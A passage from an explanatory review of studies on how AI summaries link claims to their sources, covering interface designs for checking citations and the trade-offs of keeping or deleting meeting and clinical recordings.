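Usability studies mostly measure whether people find a design pleasant, easy or trustworthy. The click-to-inspect system from Parambath and colleagues, which links each summary sentence to the most similar sentence in the source, did very well on these measures. Between November 2023 and January 2024, 46 doctors and medical students tried it in half-hour video calls. Clicking a sentence opened the original note beside the summary, scrolled to the matching sentence and highlighted it. Participants gave the system an average of 86.25 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question survey. When asked how likely they were to recommend it, 22 gave it 9 or 10 and six gave it 6 or lower.

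Participants liked having no citation numbers because they could read without interruption, and they wanted to check only important or surprising claims. They also thought one source sentence was enough. But the researchers didn't measure how long checks took or whether anyone caught an error, and they didn't compare the design with another. Someone satisfied with one relevant sentence also can't know what a second would have shown. All three authors hold shares in the company that makes the system.

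*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) compared reference numbers with highlights and found that participants preferred one but could check the answer more easily with the other. The participants, 104 employees of a technology company, read an AI answer about Beyoncé's films with a short Wikipedia passage below it. About half of the answer was wrong; for example, it swapped the years of two films. Participants first saw the answer without links, then in two other versions, one with numbers leading to sentences in the passage and one with the relevant parts of the passage highlighted.

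| Average rating out of 7 | No links | Reference numbers | Highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI | 2.63 | 3.40 | 3.23 |
| Ease of judging the answer's accuracy | 4.29 | 3.81 | 3.81 |

Participants preferred both designs to the plain version, and by almost the same amount, even though they found the answer harder to check with either design. Some said the markings overwhelmed or distracted them. The passage was only five sentences long and always visible, so the links couldn't save participants any searching, whereas they would in an hour-long transcript. Everyone also saw the plain version first and then six colour-coded versions that flagged the errors, so the colour-coded versions may account for part of the rise in trust. The study didn't measure how many errors participants found.

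In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) compared four ways of displaying web sources, using records of what 372 people did while writing a short argumentative essay with a chatbot's help. The sources appeared in a list that users had to expand, on cards that popped up when users hovered over a citation number, in a list at the foot of each answer, or in a sidebar that lined up each source with the sentence citing it. Trust didn't differ significantly between the designs.

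People with the expandable list opened an average of 4.5 sources and spent 69 seconds reading them, compared with 1.2 sources and 23 seconds for people with the pop-up cards. Many people seem to have relied on a preview instead of opening the full source, which is harmless if the preview contains what they need. The sidebar and footer groups moved the mouse over source cards far more often, but some of this may have been accidental because those cards were always on the screen.

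The sidebar seemed to help when there were many citations. When there were few, its users wrote weaker essays than people with the expandable list and rated the chatbot as less useful. Their scores improved as citations increased, and based on the paper's figures, the two groups' essays would be about equally good at very roughly 18 citations in a conversation. An AI model graded the essays for skills such as combining sources, which are quite different from spotting a wrong date. Participants also had to cite at least four sources, a reason to look at them that readers of a meeting summary don't have.

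Colour can show readers where to look. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 26 creative professionals develop climate stories with an AI tool that quoted research documents. The tool had two versions, both with numbered citation badges. One version also underlined each quote in green, yellow or red, depending on how closely its words matched the source, and let users click the quote to open the exact passage.

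Participants hovered over citations an average of 21.4 times with the colours and 3.5 times without. But 94.6% of the hovers with the colours were on the underlined quotes, which didn't respond to hovering in the plain version. Hovers on the badges fell to about 1.2 per person. Participants opened sources an average of 2.6 times with the colours and 1.8 times without, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust increased, but ratings for ease of checking barely changed.

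The colours directed attention well. On average, participants hovered over each red underline 3.2 times and each green one 0.9 times. The researchers later reviewed all 84 yellow and red quotes and found that 79 were faulty, including 37 fabrications. They didn't measure whether participants noticed the faults. The colours also show only whether the quoted words are in the source. A quote of Priya's first line would get a green underline, because she did say "by Friday".

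*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious design, which splits each sentence of a science answer into separate claims and lists excerpts that support or contradict each one. Readers can open any excerpt in the paper it came from, with a short explanation beside it. In the Priya example, such a list could show that Tom's answer and the new date contradict the Friday claim.

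Fifteen students spent ten minutes examining one claim with this design and ten examining another with a chatbot that answered questions about the same papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used scored the rewritten claims for factual correctness, and the average was 4.13 with the new design and 3.07 with the chatbot. Participants also rated the new design's features as more useful, so their preference matched their performance. The study is small and doesn't show which feature helped. Ten minutes per claim would also be impractical for meeting notes, since checking 20 claims would take over three hours.

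### What toolmakers have to choose

**Phrase or sentence links.** The large gain in the Traceable Text experiment came from links on phrases, but nobody compared them with sentence links. In the study by Do and colleagues, 53% of participants preferred accuracy colours on phrases and 27% preferred them on single words. Narrow links are harder for some models to produce. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) reports that a large Llama model's citation score was 0.398 when it had to cite single sentences and 0.677 when it cited longer passages. A sensible compromise is to let readers click on a phrase in the summary but show them a longer passage of the source. *MAPLE* (2026) proposes something similar for medical abstracts, citing whole sentences and highlighting the key words inside them, but how much this helps readers is untested.

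The pop-up cards let people return to their writing quickly, but people who used them read less of the sources. For a meeting summary, a hover box showing several turns of conversation would probably be enough for most checks, with a click opening the full transcript or recording.

No study has varied the amount of context around a linked remark and counted the errors people caught. The clinicians' satisfaction with one sentence is weak evidence that one is enough. The students who saw several excerpts did better, but their design also differed in other ways. The case for more context rests on examples in which a single remark is misleading, and on the CSIRO finding that full articles helped people more than AI explanations did when answers combined information.

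Researchers don't appear to have tested whether summaries should link every claim or only the important ones. The cost model favours linking decisions, names, dates and numbers, where mistakes are serious and checking is quick, and the clinicians wanted to check selectively. But removing the other links would save little time, and readers would have no link to follow when a seemingly minor claim turned out to matter. A tool could make every sentence clickable but show markers only on claims that deserve a check.

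Toolmakers can also warn readers to expect mistakes. In *AutoMeet*, Baeuerle, Radyschevski and Pado (2025) tested AI meeting notes with engineers in the car industry. They observed that people who had been told about likely errors were more willing to correct small ones, while those who hadn't were quicker to feel disappointed. The paper gives no figures for this.

### Keeping or deleting the recording

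All of these designs need a source to link to. Once an organisation deletes the recording, nobody can check for misheard words or wrong speaker labels, and once it deletes the transcript too, *r* falls to zero for any check against the source. But a complete record of what people said can hurt them, so an organisation deciding how long to keep it has to weigh that risk against the ability to check summaries.

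The AutoMeet researchers asked engineers whether they would agree to recording if the tool deleted the recording after processing and nobody used it for anything else. The 41 replies averaged 1.59 on a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no). The survey didn't ask about recordings that the company would keep, so it can't show how many people agreed only because of the promise of deletion. Participants also rated privacy features from 1 (very important) to 6 (not important), giving deletion an average of 2.58. They cared more about being able to start and stop the recording easily (1.76).

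Their most common objection to recording was that meetings contain personal or confidential information. Others worried that recordings would be misused, that people would speak less openly, or that passing remarks would become permanent. Baeuerle and colleagues conclude that companies should permanently delete full recordings. But readers then can't check the minutes against what was said, and the researchers' own tool got between 23% and 65% of words wrong in its transcripts. It turned the engineering term "sintering" into "centering", for example. An engineer reading the minutes a month later could probably guess the right word, but would have no such clue that a measurement was wrong.

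AI scribes usually keep recordings and transcripts only briefly. UCLA Health deletes both after 14 days, according to Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*, and only the note stays in the patient's record. A blog's account of the New England Journal of Medicine article *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025) reports that most US institutions, and perhaps all, delete transcripts once the note is final, mainly because lawyers could use them in malpractice cases. This claim rests on conversations among colleagues, since hospitals don't usually publish their policies. In Australia, Digital Rights Watch's *Off the record* found that how scribe companies handled data varied widely and was often unclear. Fewer than 7% of the medical providers using scribes mentioned them in their privacy policies.

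Deleting recordings of consultations protects people other than the patient and clinician. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* points out that recordings capture details about relatives and friends who never agreed to it, and that someone could request the material during a complaint or lawsuit. A stolen archive of recordings would also do far more damage than stolen short notes.

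The argument for keeping the transcript or recording is that mistakes are often noticed late. A patient may see a wrong diagnosis in the record only at the next appointment, months after the audio was deleted. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* adds that a patient's own words can make their account harder to ignore or play down, but acknowledges that storing them carries security and legal risks. A transcript that contradicts the note could expose a clinician to a claim, but it could also protect the clinician by showing that they gave a warning the AI left out.

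In *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026) propose keeping audio for a short, disclosed period with restricted access, for instance until the clinician has approved the transcript, and then deleting it permanently. Transcripts with identifying details replaced would be kept for audits of care, separate from any disciplinary process. This is a policy argument that nobody has yet tested at scale, and deleting the audio once the clinician approves the transcript may be too soon for colleagues who read the note later.

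Keeping only the linked passages would take much less storage, but it would also preserve the tool's mistakes. In Priya's case, the archive would hold the line about Friday but not the two lines that corrected it. It seems better to keep the whole transcript for a limited time, based on when people will act on the summary. Two weeks would be long enough for the legal team to find out why no draft arrived on Friday. Dragon Copilot's 90-day maximum would be too short for a medication list that another doctor will first read in six months.
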